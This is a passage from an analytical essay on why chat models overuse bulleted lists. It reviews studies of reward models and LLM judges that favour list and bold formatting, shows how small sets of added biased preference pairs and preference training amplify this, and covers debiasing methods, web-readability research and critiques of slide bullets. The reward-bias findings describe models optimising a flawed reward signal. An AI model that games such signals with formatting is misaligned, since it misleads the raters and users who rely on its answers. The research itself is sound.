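| GPT-4 Turbo | Chat model acting as judge | 75.75% | 89.5% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | Reward model | 68.5% | 95.5% |
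| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Reward model that scores several qualities separately | 50.5% | 98% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | Reward implied by a DPO-trained chat model | 50% | 37.5% |

Two of the list figures conflict with the paper's own detailed counts. As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo chose the list in 44.5% of pairs, the plain version in 2.5%, and neither in 53%. It usually had no preference, but almost always chose the list when it had one. Counting each tie as half a win gives the list 71%, not 75.75%. For Zephyr, the detailed count gives 82% instead of 50%, so it is unclear whether that judge favoured lists.

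OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove several other biases. The retraining reduced its preference for bold text but raised its preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%.

A preference for layout can outweigh a preference for content. In one example, GPT-4 compared two answers to the question of what the last word spoken at the end of the world would be. It preferred an answer that drew on the Bible and Dostoevsky to one that offered four invented scenarios. When the researchers numbered the scenarios and put their titles in bold, GPT-4 preferred the scenarios, even though the new version had lost a sentence from the first scenario.

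These tests are about list marks. Both versions in a pair can have the same list-form organisation and equally generic content.

The win rates also can't be used directly in the calculation above. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the 65% of human choices that favour lists into a gap in reward. But a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so a 93.5% win rate means only that the list version scored higher in 93.5% of pairs. It could have won each time by 2 points or by 0.01, and only the larger margin would have much effect on training.

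### How few examples it takes

To find out how a reward model learns this preference, Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 preference pairs, removed those containing lists, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then trained other reward models on the same data plus a few matched pairs whose labels always favoured the list.

| Share of added pairs | Approximate number | List version wins |
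|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 51% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 74% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | 79.5% |

About 100 pairs produced most of the effect. For bold text, the rate rose later, from 57.5% without added pairs to 66% at 0.35% and 88% at 0.70%.

The experiment made the preference for lists unusually easy to learn. The answers in each added pair differed only in whether they used a list, so nothing else could explain the label, and the researchers had deleted the pairs that might have contradicted the pattern. In ordinary preference data, lists appear among both the preferred and the rejected answers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a small imbalance in a large dataset is harmless.

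### What happens to the chat model

Zhang and colleagues then trained a chat model using a reward model whose training data had added list and bold pairs. They started from a version of Llama 3 trained only with SFT and compared three methods. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the answers, the reward model ranks them, and the chat model trains on the resulting pairs. Iterative DPO repeats this for three rounds, with new answers from the latest model each time. In PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, the reward model also scores new answers as the chat model changes. The table includes two models that other teams trained from the same starting point with their own reward models.

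| Model | Answers with a list | Answers with bold |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT only | 27.0% | 0.4% |
| Offline DPO | 44.8% | 4.2% |
| PPO | 46.9% | 22.7% |
| Iterative DPO | 55.6% | 26.9% |
| Other team, iterative DPO (RLHFlow) | 48.7% | 41.5% |
| Other team, PPO (OpenRLHF) | 57.4% | 7.9% |

List use rose under every method, and most under methods that kept collecting new answers. After one round on 20,000 questions, iterative DPO produced about as much list and bold formatting as offline DPO did with 60,000. One reason may be that each round penalized drift from the previous round's model, not from the original model. In the ideal calculation, three rounds at a penalty strength of β = 0.1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.033.

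The models in the last two rows were trained without added biased pairs, yet they ended up using about as many lists as the others. The added pairs therefore can't fully explain the rise in the other rows, and may not be the main cause. This supports the preference view, because it means that ordinary preference training roughly doubled the use of lists. But it doesn't show whether the training rewarded the lists themselves or something that came with them.

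Another experiment raises the same doubt. Zhang and colleagues used four reward models to train a more fully trained Llama 3 chat model, which already used lists in more than half its answers. All four made lists and bold text more common, including the one without added pairs, which had scored the list version higher in only 51% of matched pairs. Lists can spread under a reward that doesn't favour list formatting if answers with lists score well for other reasons, as the theorem of Shapira and colleagues allows.

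None of these models came close to 99.5%. The gap is clearest in a test without further training, in which a chat model writes several answers to each question and the reward model picks the best. With one answer per question, 57.1% of answers contained a list. With 256 to choose from, and a reward model that favoured both lists and bold, 64.4% of the chosen answers did. If the bonus for a list had outweighed everything else, an answer with a list would have been chosen whenever the 256 included one. Differences in content must usually have mattered more, except on questions where the chat model never wrote a list.

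More recent chat models don't use lists for everything either. Qiu and colleagues found that the question largely determines whether a list appears. Optimization could produce that pattern if judges favour lists for some kinds of question and prose for others. The model would then move towards always using a list for the first kind and never for the second. A model that had learned when lists are useful would behave the same way.

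The training experiments counted lists and bold text. They didn't measure whether the answers became more generic, so the evidence that preference training rewards generic content is much weaker than the evidence that it rewards lists. The argument about raters who don't know the asker is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it.

### How a format can win without a vote

Preference training can also favor a format that no judge preferred. While applying RLHF to commercial products, researchers at Skywork AI noticed that their models tended to settle into one format whatever the user had requested. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace this to the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the gap between two answers' scores. Training therefore does not correct an error that raises both scores equally.

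Suppose the training data contain requests for technical articles, each with two articles to compare, and requests for advertisements, each with two advertisements. The labels show which article or advertisement in each pair is better, but not how articles should score relative to advertisements. Because the reward model reads the request and the answer together, it can give the article format a high score in general. This does no harm until the chat model, during reinforcement learning, writes an article for someone who wanted an advertisement.

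Wang, Shi and colleagues show a case of this. When the request was for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, their ordinary reward model gave a technical article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15. At β = 0.1, that gap of 0.14 would multiply the odds of the article by about four. They then trained the reward model to estimate the average score for each request and subtracted that estimate. After this correction, the advertisement scored higher than the article, at −4.19 compared with −5.76.

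The formats in this study were genres, such as technical articles, advertisements and poetry, not bulleted lists. The researchers report the drift towards one format from experience. They measured the bias in the reward model's scores, not how often the trained chat model chose the wrong genre. Still, the same gap in the data could affect lists. If labellers compared lists only with other lists, a reward model could score lists too high or too low relative to connected prose, and the labels would not correct the error.

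### Judges that don't favour lists

ArmoRM favoured lists in 50.5% of pairs, and a reward model trained without list pairs did so in 51%. These results are good evidence against the claim that preference training must produce lists, but weaker evidence against the claim that it often does. ArmoRM favoured bold text in 98% of pairs, and bold lead-ins are a large part of how the nursing answer looks. Its near-even split on lists also doesn't mean it was indifferent to them. It recorded no ties, so it favoured the list in about half the pairs, and training could still make lists more common on the questions where it favoured them.

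The models in *From Lists to Emojis* date from 2024 or earlier, so later judges might no longer have the problem. Most of the evidence on later judges comes from RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model must score a correct answer above one with a deliberate error. On its hard pairs, the wrong answer is longer, has more Markdown, or both. Guessing would give 50%. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports scores between 42% and 63% for several older reward models. The best of the newer Skywork-V2 series scored 93.5% after training on 40 million preference pairs, while an earlier Skywork reward model of the same size, also from the Llama 3.1 family, scored 49.3%. Training on better data can therefore make a reward model put correctness ahead of layout.

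But layout may still matter when both answers are correct. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected human votes for the shorter of two answers, in cases where it also had no more formatting than the other. The five open reward models they tested agreed with those votes between 20% and 51% of the time. One of them, a small Skywork-V2 model, scored 60% on the hard pairs of RM-Bench but agreed with only 23% of the votes. The test doesn't separate length from formatting, so the low agreement can't be attributed to lists alone. It is still closer to the nursing case, where there may be no error to find.

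Two other results isolate Markdown better. One reward model in *HelpSteer3-Preference* scored the correct answer above a wrong answer of similar style 83.3% of the time, but only 75.8% of the time when the wrong answer had Markdown. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 500 pairs with identical wording, one version in Markdown and one in plain text, to find the internal features of six reward models that respond to formatting. Switching off ten of these features raised accuracy on the hard pairs by an average of 7.3 points, so formatting must have played some part in the scores. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and chat models acting as judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time.

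So the preference for lists persists in reward models newer than those from 2024, although its strength varies widely and good data can reduce its harm. It is uncertain how far this applies to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because the tests covered only open reward models.

### Removing the reward for lists

If a reward for lists causes the habit, developers could delete the list examples from their preference data. Zhang and colleagues tried this for lists and bold text together. It nearly removed the bias, cutting the win rate for lists from 92.5% to 52.5%. But it also removed 57% of their training pairs and made the reward model less accurate at other judgments. Its accuracy on the harder chat questions of a standard test fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

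Their alternative keeps the data and splits the reward in two. One part, r_A, is supposed to represent the quality of the answer, and the other, r_D, its format. The sum of the two has to predict the judges' choices in the usual way. A second term in the training objective controls how each part relates to the number of list items:

penalty = |corr(r_A, list items)| − corr(r_D, list items)

Minimizing this penalty during training pushes r_A's correlation with the number of list items towards zero and r_D's towards 1. The effect of lists on the judges' choices should therefore end up in r_D, which developers can then discard.

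Zhang and colleagues write that they keep only r_D as the reward, but r_D is the part that rises with the number of list items. They must mean r_A, the part they call authentic. Their method follows *ODIN* (2024), which splits the reward in the same way and discards the part that tracks length. The win rate for lists also fell from 92.5% to 54%, which makes sense only if they kept r_A.

A further change kept the reward model accurate. In many batches of training data, few or no answers contain the format, and a correlation with values that are all zero is meaningless. The researchers therefore grouped the pairs that did contain the format and skipped the penalty for the others. With this change and a weak penalty, accuracy on the harder chat questions was 72.9%, compared with 71.4% for the uncorrected reward model.

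*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeats the set-up with a different correction and also gets results close to 50%. Its uncorrected figures, 89.0% for bold and 92.5% for lists, are the same as those in the earlier paper, so they may come from there and shouldn't count as an independent replication.

Zhang and colleagues used their corrected reward model to rank existing chat models, and most of the Llama models fell in the ranking. They don't report training a chat model with it, which would be the best test of the preference view. If lists increased just as much with a corrected reward, the reward for list marks could not have caused the increase.

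Slocum and colleagues reduce the amplification without changing the judges' preference. The usual penalty keeps the model near its starting point and its answers varied, with a single weight, β, controlling both effects. Slocum and colleagues give variety a separate weight, α. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the 65% preference from the first calculation would raise a model's share of lists from 30% to 63%, instead of to 99.5%. In their experiments, however, answer quality declined when α was too high, and intermediate values worked best.

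Neither correction would do much to change an answer that is organized as a list but not formatted as one. The penalty on r_A depends on a count of list items, so a chat model trained on the corrected reward could drop the numerals and keep the same five considerations about nursing, in the same order and with the same balanced conclusion.

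## The view that lists serve readers

A preference for lists is a bias only if lists don't help. Many people who read on screens want one fact, or want to check that they haven't forgotten anything, and a list is quicker to search than a paragraph. Suppose a parent at an airport asks which documents a child with a different surname needs for a flight. If the answer puts the passport, the birth certificate and the other parent's letter of consent on separate lines, the parent can go through a bag and tick them off. Numbering the items also helps, because the parent can then ask, "What should number 3 say?" On this view, the judges who chose lists during preference training were often right, and models picked up lists from web pages whose writers had chosen that layout to help readers.

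Even the nursing answer can be defended, because a one-line question doesn't reveal whether the asker has savings, children or a college nearby. OpenAI wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". The model can name everything that might matter and let the asker skip what doesn't apply. But the friend's reply handles the same missing information with an "if", which lets each asker follow the part that applies.

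### What the web studies measured

Much of the evidence for writing in lists comes from 1990s research on websites. In *How Users Read on the Web*, Nielsen (1997) reported that 79% of the people he and John Morkes tested always scanned a new page, while 16% read word by word. He concluded that web pages need highlighted keywords, meaningful subheadings and bulleted lists, and that each paragraph should contain only one idea because readers tend to skip any others.

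In *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective*, Nielsen and Morkes compared five versions of a website about Nebraska. The control version was promotional in tone. The other four changed its length, layout, wording, or all three.

| Version | What changed | Gain in measured usability over the control |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | Fewer words | 58% |
| Scannable | Subheadings, bold text and bullets | 47% |
| Objective | Neutral wording in place of boasts | 27% |
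| Combined | All three changes | 124% |

One passage named six tourist attractions and their visitor numbers. The scannable version gave each attraction its own line, so a reader who wanted the figure for Carhenge (86,598) could find it at a glance. Readers answered questions such as when Nebraska became a state, and named the attractions they remembered. According to Wylie Communications (2023), a writing consultancy, the measures included how long readers took to find answers, the share they got wrong and how much they recalled.

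The 47% gain came from layout alone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of lists, because the subheadings and bold text changed along with the bullets. It is also a gain in an overall score, so it doesn't mean that people read 47% faster or remembered 47% more.

Cutting words helped more than changing the layout, so a reader might do as well with a short paragraph as with a long list. The study also didn't test a concise, neutral version without list formatting, which would show how much layout adds to text that is already well written. If the gains from brevity and neutral wording simply add up, that version would have scored 85% above the control, and the new layout would have raised its score by about a fifth (2.24 / 1.85 ≈ 1.21). If those two gains overlap, layout accounts for more. *Applying Writing Guidelines to Web Pages*, a follow-up on the website of the computer company Sun, reports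 a gain of 159%, but again with all three changes made together, so it doesn't show how much layout contributed.

In 1995 Morrow, Leirer and Altieri reported a more direct comparison of formats, in which lists improved medication instructions for older adults. Like the Nebraska attractions, the contents of a medicine leaflet are mostly separate items, and a patient may need to find the dose without rereading the side effects.

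None of these experiments used answers from chat models, and the results may not carry over to all such answers. People may scan a new web page to decide whether it is worth reading, but someone who has asked a chat model a question already knows that the reply is meant for them and may read it more closely. The experiments also tested whether people could find and remember facts, but not whether they made better decisions, which is what the would-be nurse needs help with.

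### What a scanning reader finds

Writing guides have turned this research into general advice. ODPHP, the US government's office for disease prevention and health promotion, tells writers of health pages to turn sentences into lists when possible, because people skip text that looks hard to read, even when it's important. The University of Illinois' *TL;DR* (2026), a talk for people who run websites, repeats the advice to be concise and scannable, and reports that the average user reads about 20% of a page.

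ODPHP also recommends splitting any list of more than seven items, and Northern Illinois University warns that long lists are harder to scan and nested lists are harder to understand. The ChatGPT answers that Xue and colleagues studied averaged more than seven list items, though these may have been spread across several short lists. The answers also contained so much bold text that it did little to show readers which parts mattered most.

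Scanning also works only if the words that stand out are informative. A reader who scans the nursing answer sees five topic names, "Finances", "Motivation", "Lifestyle", "Job market" and "Alternatives", and could probably have guessed most of them. If one of the bold headings were "Work some night shifts before you resign", the same reader would get some advice. So the web research is a good argument for list formatting where the content warrants it, but it doesn't support generic content.

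### Checking one item at a time

A second argument for lists is that they make errors easier to isolate. Suppose an answer contains five claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being right. All five will be right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). In the other 41% of cases, a reader who accepts or rejects the answer as a whole will either believe at least one false claim or discard an average of 3.8 true ones. A reader who checks the claims separately can drop the false ones and keep the rest.

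This helps the parent at the airport, who can look up the rule on consent letters without questioning the need for a passport. But lists have this advantage over paragraphs only if readers accept or reject a paragraph as a whole. A careful reader can check a paragraph sentence by sentence, and a hurried one may not check a list at all. The Nebraska study can't settle this because it counted wrong answers to questions about the site and didn't measure whether readers noticed when the site itself was wrong.

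The argument also requires claims that could turn out to be false. In the nursing answer, "Demand for nurses is strong" is such a claim, since the asker can look up local vacancies. "Nursing can be deeply rewarding" and "Shift work can be demanding" are too weak to be worth checking. A generic list can pass an item-by-item check because its claims are so weak.

Checking items separately can also miss mistakes in how they fit together. An answer might say, "The course lasts three years and your savings cover one, so you need a grant or part-time work before you enrol." If the course turns out to last only one year, the asker can see from the word "so" that the advice no longer follows. A list might give the length of the course, the asker's savings and the advice to find a grant as three separate points. The asker could then correct the first and leave the third in place, although the reason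 for it has gone. And if the list left out the savings, checking every item wouldn't reveal the gap.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In its summary of the February 2025 version, OpenAI described the section on style as default guidance on formatting and delivery, meant to make answers clear and usable whether they consisted of "neat bullet points", code or speech. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that users can ask for a different format, and that a model should adjust defaults such as tone and style to the context, even without an explicit request.

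The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's release notes for the same day, which appear in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), add that the update "retires most detailed style guidance". *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports from the changelog that style should now depend more on what users prefer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the old and new texts and found that guidelines, the lowest level of instruction, are still weak defaults that context can override.

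This policy fits the view that the form of an answer should serve the reader, but it helps less when the model has no information about the reader's preferences. The would-be nurse has sent one sentence, so unless earlier chats or saved settings offer a clue, the answer will probably take whatever form training has made most likely. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

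One of OpenAI's own examples shows how close a good answer can come to the familiar template. The March 2026 essay includes a model reply to someone who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI says such examples are also meant to show the style it wants. The reply opens with a remark about regulation and competition, then continues, "Here's a structured business plan to guide you". A business plan is a structured document, so the form suits the request. But much the same opening would introduce the five points if "nursing" replaced "tobacco".

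OpenAI tests its models against the Spec, but its published results provide little information about lists. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses, or fewer than three prompts per clause. A grader model scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if its median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The prompts cover every policy section that applies to text conversations, so they cover the style guidance in force in March 2026, but Guo and Wolfe report scores for whole models and broad sections, not for the choice between a list and prose.

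One of their examples does concern format. A developer has instructed the model to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks for three. The model passes if it writes only one. This tests whether a model obeys a stated format, but people who complain about lists usually mean that the model chose badly when nobody had specified a format. The tests also predate the October rewrite, which removed much of the guidance on style.

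### Complaints about lists

Some users complain that lists get in their way. In the OpenAI forum thread that Sam started, the main complaint is about lists in letters and other documents that should read as continuous text. Sam adds that ChatGPT sometimes used bullets even when asked for paragraphs, and that removing them by hand took time. Another user, who wanted to brainstorm, had to scroll through lists of more than ten bullets. Someone else objected that the model "tries to cover every possible angle".

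A defender of lists can reply that a forum thread is a poor sample. People who are happy with their answers have little reason to seek out a thread about bullet points, so the number of complaints doesn't show how common the problem is. Most of the complaints are also about lists used in the wrong place. Bullets don't belong in an email to a landlord, but that doesn't make them wrong for a packing list. The user who wanted to brainstorm said that bullet points themselves weren't the problem.

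The reply is right that the thread can show little, but OpenAI evidently thought the problem was worth fixing. In its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI promised in May that an update to GPT-5.5 Instant would produce fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". A February update to GPT-5.2 Instant was supposed to put the most important information first more reliably when users asked for advice or instructions. That change addresses the equal weighting of points, which would be a fault even without bullets. OpenAI gave no figures for either change.

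Misplaced lists don't explain every complaint either. Brainstorming seems to be a good use for a list, because the user wants several separate ideas. The users in the thread were unhappy because the model didn't select the best ideas and left them to sort through everything it could generate. A list of five good ideas might have satisfied them, but presenting fifteen ideas in paragraphs probably wouldn't have helped.

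Helpfulness to readers alone also can't explain why models put bullets in an email or keep using them after a user asks for paragraphs. Habits learned from examples or strengthened by rewards can explain those cases. Both explanations can be true, since a layout that helps with many questions could earn a reward and then spread to questions where it doesn't help.

The case for lists therefore covers procedures and comparisons, which plainly call for a list, as well as looking up a fact and checking that nothing is missing. It doesn't cover letters, emails or casual conversation, where the text has to sound like one person addressing another. Advice on a decision falls in between. Someone who has already decided to become a nurse could use the five points as a last check before handing in their notice, but someone still deciding gets less from them because separate lines don't show how the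 points affect each other.

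## The view that lists take the place of argument

On the argument view, the main fault of the nursing answer is that it doesn't rank its five points or explain how they relate. Doing so is the hard part of answering, and a list can look finished without it. People made the same complaint about business plans and slides long before chat models existed.

### Business plans at 3M

After criticising hundreds of plans, Gordon Shaw, who oversaw strategic planning at 3M, came to see most of them as lists of "good things to do" that never explained how the business would beat its competitors. *Strategic Stories* (Shaw, Brown and Bromiley, 1998) blames much of this on the bullet format.

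Shaw and colleagues complain first that bulleted plans are generic. One 3M unit proposed to reduce costs, introduce new products faster and "increase responsiveness", goals that almost any company could adopt. They don't think the managers were incompetent. "Increase responsiveness" might have meant delivering on time in a market where suppliers are usually late, which would be a real advantage, but the executives who read the plan couldn't tell.

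They also argue that a list can show only three relations between its items, and only one at a time: order in time, order of importance, or membership of the same set. It can't show causes. Their example is a five-year plan with three goals: raise market share by 25%, raise profits by 30%, and launch ten new products a year. Perhaps better marketing will raise market share, the extra sales will raise profits, and the profits will pay for new products. Perhaps new products will raise both share and profits. Or perhaps windfall profits will pay for advertising and new products, which will then raise market share. The list fits all three explanations, but each would require the company to spend its money on different things first.

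Shaw and colleagues recommend writing the plan as a story. Their example is 3M's Fleet Graphics division, which makes the large logos on trucks and aircraft. In the bulleted version of its plan, the division would raise its market share from 40% to 50%, regain its lead in product development and close 50% more sales. In the story, 3M's patents are expiring while three rivals compete on price. 3M has higher overheads, so it can't win on price without better technology. It will therefore develop new films and adhesives, and store and print its graphics digitally, which cuts delivery from as much as four weeks to as little as three hours. The sales staff will need training to sell the unfamiliar products.

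The story gives reasons that the bullets leave out, but the comparison isn't a fair test of format because the story is many times longer and contains facts about rivals and patents that would also have improved a list. The condensed version in the article gives no reason why market share should reach 50% rather than 45%. Shaw and colleagues also don't report whether units that planned in stories had better business results.

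Jeff Bezos reached a similar view at Amazon, where he banned PowerPoint from his senior team's meetings in 2004. In an email that appears in Business Insider's *A 2004 email from Jeff Bezos explains why Powerpoint presentations aren't allowed*, he wrote that a four-page memo is harder to write than a 20-page PowerPoint because the writer has to understand "what's more important than what" and how things are related. He added that a bulleted list typed in Word would be just as bad.

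### The last line of a NASA slide

Tufte (2003), in *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint*, applied the criticism to the fatal last flight of the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, foam debris struck the shuttle's left wing 81 seconds after lift-off. While the shuttle was in orbit, Boeing engineers used a computer model to estimate the damage and presented their results to NASA on slides. The most important slide arranged 11 short sentences in a hierarchy of six levels. Its title stated that test data indicated "conservatism", and a line below explained that the model had predicted more damage in tests than occurred. The last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests.

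The model overestimated damage in the tests, but the foam that hit Columbia was 640 times larger than the test pieces, so the tests couldn't show whether the model was reliable in this case. To connect these facts in a sentence, the engineers would have had to decide what followed from the size of the foam. On the slide, they could state both without relating them. NASA's managers concluded that Columbia was safe, but the shuttle broke up during re-entry because of the damage to its wing.

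The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) adopted much of Tufte's analysis, though it put the size difference at 400 times, based on later work. The board thought a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realising that lives were at risk. It also criticised NASA for using slides in place of technical papers.

The designer Don Norman disagreed. *In Defense of PowerPoint* argues that the engineers had already considered the size of the foam and wrongly dismissed it, which is why they put it in small type at the bottom of the slide. On his account, they made the mistake before they wrote the slide. The board's findings give this some support, because they describe managers who rushed to a conclusion they had already formed and never received worried emails from engineers. So it's uncertain whether a well-written paragraph would have saved the crew. Even if Norman is right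 about the engineers, their readers were less likely to catch the mistake because the slide didn't connect the evidence to the conclusion.

The slide is weaker evidence against giving points equal weight, because its six levels did rank the information, but the engineers ranked the crucial fact too low.

### Who supplies the missing reasoning

Defenders of slides reply that a slide is only part of a presentation. Farkas, in *A Heuristic for Reasoning about PowerPoint Deck Design*, argues that bullet points should give only the main ideas, because the presenter will explain them. The gaps this leaves may even help a group. *Strategy and PowerPoint* is an ethnographic study of how people in one organisation used slides to make strategy. According to the abstract quoted in Experientia's *Strategy, ethnography and PowerPoint*, slides made room for discussion and let people recombine and adjust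 ideas as they went.

Both defences rely on people who can supply what the list leaves out. A chat answer comes without a presenter, though the user can get the explanation by asking a follow-up question. This works when the user knows what is missing, but a would-be nurse, for example, may not think to ask how soon a nurse's pay would cover the fees.

Other critics of Tufte accept the point about lists but object to blaming the software. Bob Horn, a political scientist whom Atkinson quotes in *Five Experts Dispute Edward Tufte on PowerPoint*, agrees that it's hard to show causes in a bulleted list but says the same is true on paper. He also recommends a subheading for every paragraph, because subheadings help readers skip and help many writers think more clearly.

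Tufte concedes that PowerPoint's templates may improve 10% or 20% of presentations by organising very disorganised speakers. He thinks they damage the other 80%, but doesn't say how he arrived at these numbers. If he's roughly right, a list might improve the answers of a weak chat model and worsen those of a better one.

### One question answered twice

An invented example shows what a list lets a writer leave out. The owner of a café that closes at four asks, "Should we open in the evenings?" Here is a list-form answer:

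> 1. **Demand:** Evening opening could bring in new customers. Research what local people want.
> 2. **Costs:** Longer hours mean higher wages and energy bills. Review your budget.
> 3. **Staff:** Some employees may not want to work late. Discuss it with your team.
> 4. **Menu:** Evening customers may expect different food and drink. Consider adding new dishes.
> 5. **Permission:** Your lease or licence may limit your hours. Check the terms.

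And here is a short argument that uses the same five considerations:

> I'd check your lease and licence first, because they may forbid evening trade. If they allow it, you could open two evenings a week for six weeks, with your current menu and staff who volunteer. A short trial can show how many people would come after work, which your daytime sales can't. It's worth continuing if the evening takings, minus the cost of ingredients, cover the extra wages and energy. You can leave out the rent, since you pay that anyway. If the street is deserted by five, I'd skip the trial.

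The argument is 26 words longer. To write it, someone had to make four decisions that the writer of the list could avoid.

| Decision | In the argument | In the list |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Permission comes first, because a refusal settles the matter | Permission comes fifth, for no stated reason |
| Cause and effect | Opening later raises wages and energy costs but not the rent, so the rent doesn't count | Costs rise, but nothing relates them to takings |
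| Exceptions | Skip the trial if the street is deserted by five | None |
| Conclusion | Run a six-week trial, then continue if takings cover the extra costs | None |

Any of these decisions could be wrong. The owner might object that nobody wants scones at eight in the evening, so a trial with the daytime menu could fail even if there were plenty of demand for dinner. The owner could make this good objection because the answer recommended a particular trial. There is much less to disagree with in the list. It includes the point that evening customers may expect different food, but the owner has to work out what this means for the decision.

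### Why breadth can win without a taste for bullets

A chat model might give broad answers even if nobody who trained it liked bullets. The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the café owner has one main concern, which is equally likely to be any of the five. An answer that develops a single point is worth 1 to the owner if it picks the right concern and 0 if it doesn't. A list of five short points always covers the right concern, but only briefly, so it's always worth 0.5. The average values are:

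List: 0.5

One developed point: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2

The list wins easily. Developing one point pays only if the model can identify the owner's concern with a probability above 0.5.

Context can raise that probability if it is informative. If the owner mentions that the lease and licence allow evening trade, four concerns remain and the probability rises only to 0.25. Ruling out three concerns raises it only to 0.5, which makes the two answers equally good. A detail that points towards one concern can help more. If owners with that concern are L times as likely to mention the detail as owners with any other, Bayes' rule gives a probability of L / (L + 4), which is above 0.5 when L is greater than 4. If owners who worry about staffing are ten times as likely to mention that both their baristas have young children, that remark raises the probability to 10/14, or about 0.71, and the model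 should write about staffing.

The model could also reply with a question, such as "What worries you most about it?" If the owner's answer identifies the concern 80% of the time, and the time and patience the extra exchange takes reduce the value by 0.1, then asking first and giving a developed answer afterward is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 on average, which is more than the list. But a labeller who compares two first replies sees the question and not the better answer it would have led to, so the question scores close to zero and the list is again rated higher.

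Votes can favour breadth even when the list is worth very little. Suppose a labeller has one of the five concerns in mind and votes for whichever answer helps more with it. The list wins 80% of the votes, because a little help is better than none. It would still win 80% if it were worth only 0.1, half the developed point's average of 0.2, because a vote records which answer won and not by how much. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an 80% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39, more than twice the gap produced by the 65% preference for lists in the earlier calculation. Five short paragraphs would win just as often as five bullets, and this would happen even if labellers had no preference for vague answers, though some judges may have one.

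The calculation leaves out a third option, which is to relate the concerns to each other, as the café argument did with all five in 90 words. Suppose such an answer is worth 0.7 if its reasoning is right, whatever the owner's main concern, and 0 if its reasoning is wrong. On average, it beats the list's 0.5 if the reasoning is right more than about 71% of the time (0.5 / 0.7). A model that is right less often than that would do better to write the list.

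Graham (2009), in *The List of N Things*, makes a similar point about human writers. He compares the list to a cheeseburger, which is a sensible order when you suspect a restaurant is bad, because even a poor cook can make a decent one. So readers who prefer lists aren't necessarily lazy; they may just lack confidence in the writer. Lists are also safer for the writer, who can drop an item after running out of ideas on it and keep the rest, whereas a train of thought can reach a dead end. Graham says he sometimes writes a talk as a list when the deadline is close.

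### Prose without argument, and lists with it

Paragraphs don't guarantee an argument. Graham points out that the five-paragraph essay taught in schools is a list of three things, with an introduction, a conclusion and transitions such as "Furthermore" to cover the gaps. Joining the points of the café list this way would remove the numbers without making any of the four decisions. Shaw and colleagues warn of the same problem in business plans, where a story can turn out to be bullets joined by "and then".

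A numbered list can also contain an argument:

> 1. Check your lease and licence. If either forbids evening trade, stop here.
> 2. If both allow it, and the street isn't deserted by five, open two evenings a week for six weeks, because your daytime sales can't show how many people would come after work.
> 3. Carry on only if the takings, minus ingredients, cover the extra wages and energy. Leave out the rent, which you pay anyway.

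The numbers show the order of the steps, and words such as "if" and "because" show the other relations between them. Shaw and colleagues are right that the layout of a list can show only a few relations, but the sentences inside it can express any relation the writer has worked out. Their own Fleet Graphics story introduces its three main proposals with "First", "Second" and "Third".

The argument view is therefore a much stronger criticism of separate, parallel points than of list marks. It's also uncertain how often the list form causes the missing reasoning. Shaw and colleagues believed the 3M managers could have explained their plan if someone had asked, which suggests the bullets hid some thinking the managers had already done. In other cases, people may choose a list because they haven't worked out an argument. Experiments that change only the format of an answer are a better test of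 whether the form itself does harm.

Graham's remark that a writer can remove a whole point from a list without damaging the rest suggests a check for readers. They can cross out one point and see whether anything else in the answer has to change. In a packing list nothing else changes, and this does no harm because the items don't need to explain each other. If the owner crosses out "Menu" in the café list, the other four points also stay the same. But without the advice about rent in either version of the argument, the owner may count the rent as an evening cost and give up on a trial that was making money.

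## Do people prefer lists, or what comes with them?

The five-point answer to the nursing question has numerals and bold headings, covers more topics than a reply that develops one point, and would often be longer. Someone who votes for it may like any of these features, and we can't tell which from the vote. Rewarding lists gives readers what they want if they like lists because lists help them, but if they mainly like the wider coverage and would be just as happy to get it in paragraphs, it teaches models a layout that readers don't need.

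### Rewriting answers to change one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning, compares how people and models choose between answers that differ mainly in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. The structure test used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chat models and vote for the better answer. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to be "more structured" without changing anything else, and then rewrote the structured version into a plainer one. People and models compared the two rewritten versions, so the side effects of rewriting applied to both.

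Three paid participants from the US or UK judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four open reward models and three chat models acting as judges also made the comparison. The paper then calculates two measures for each feature:

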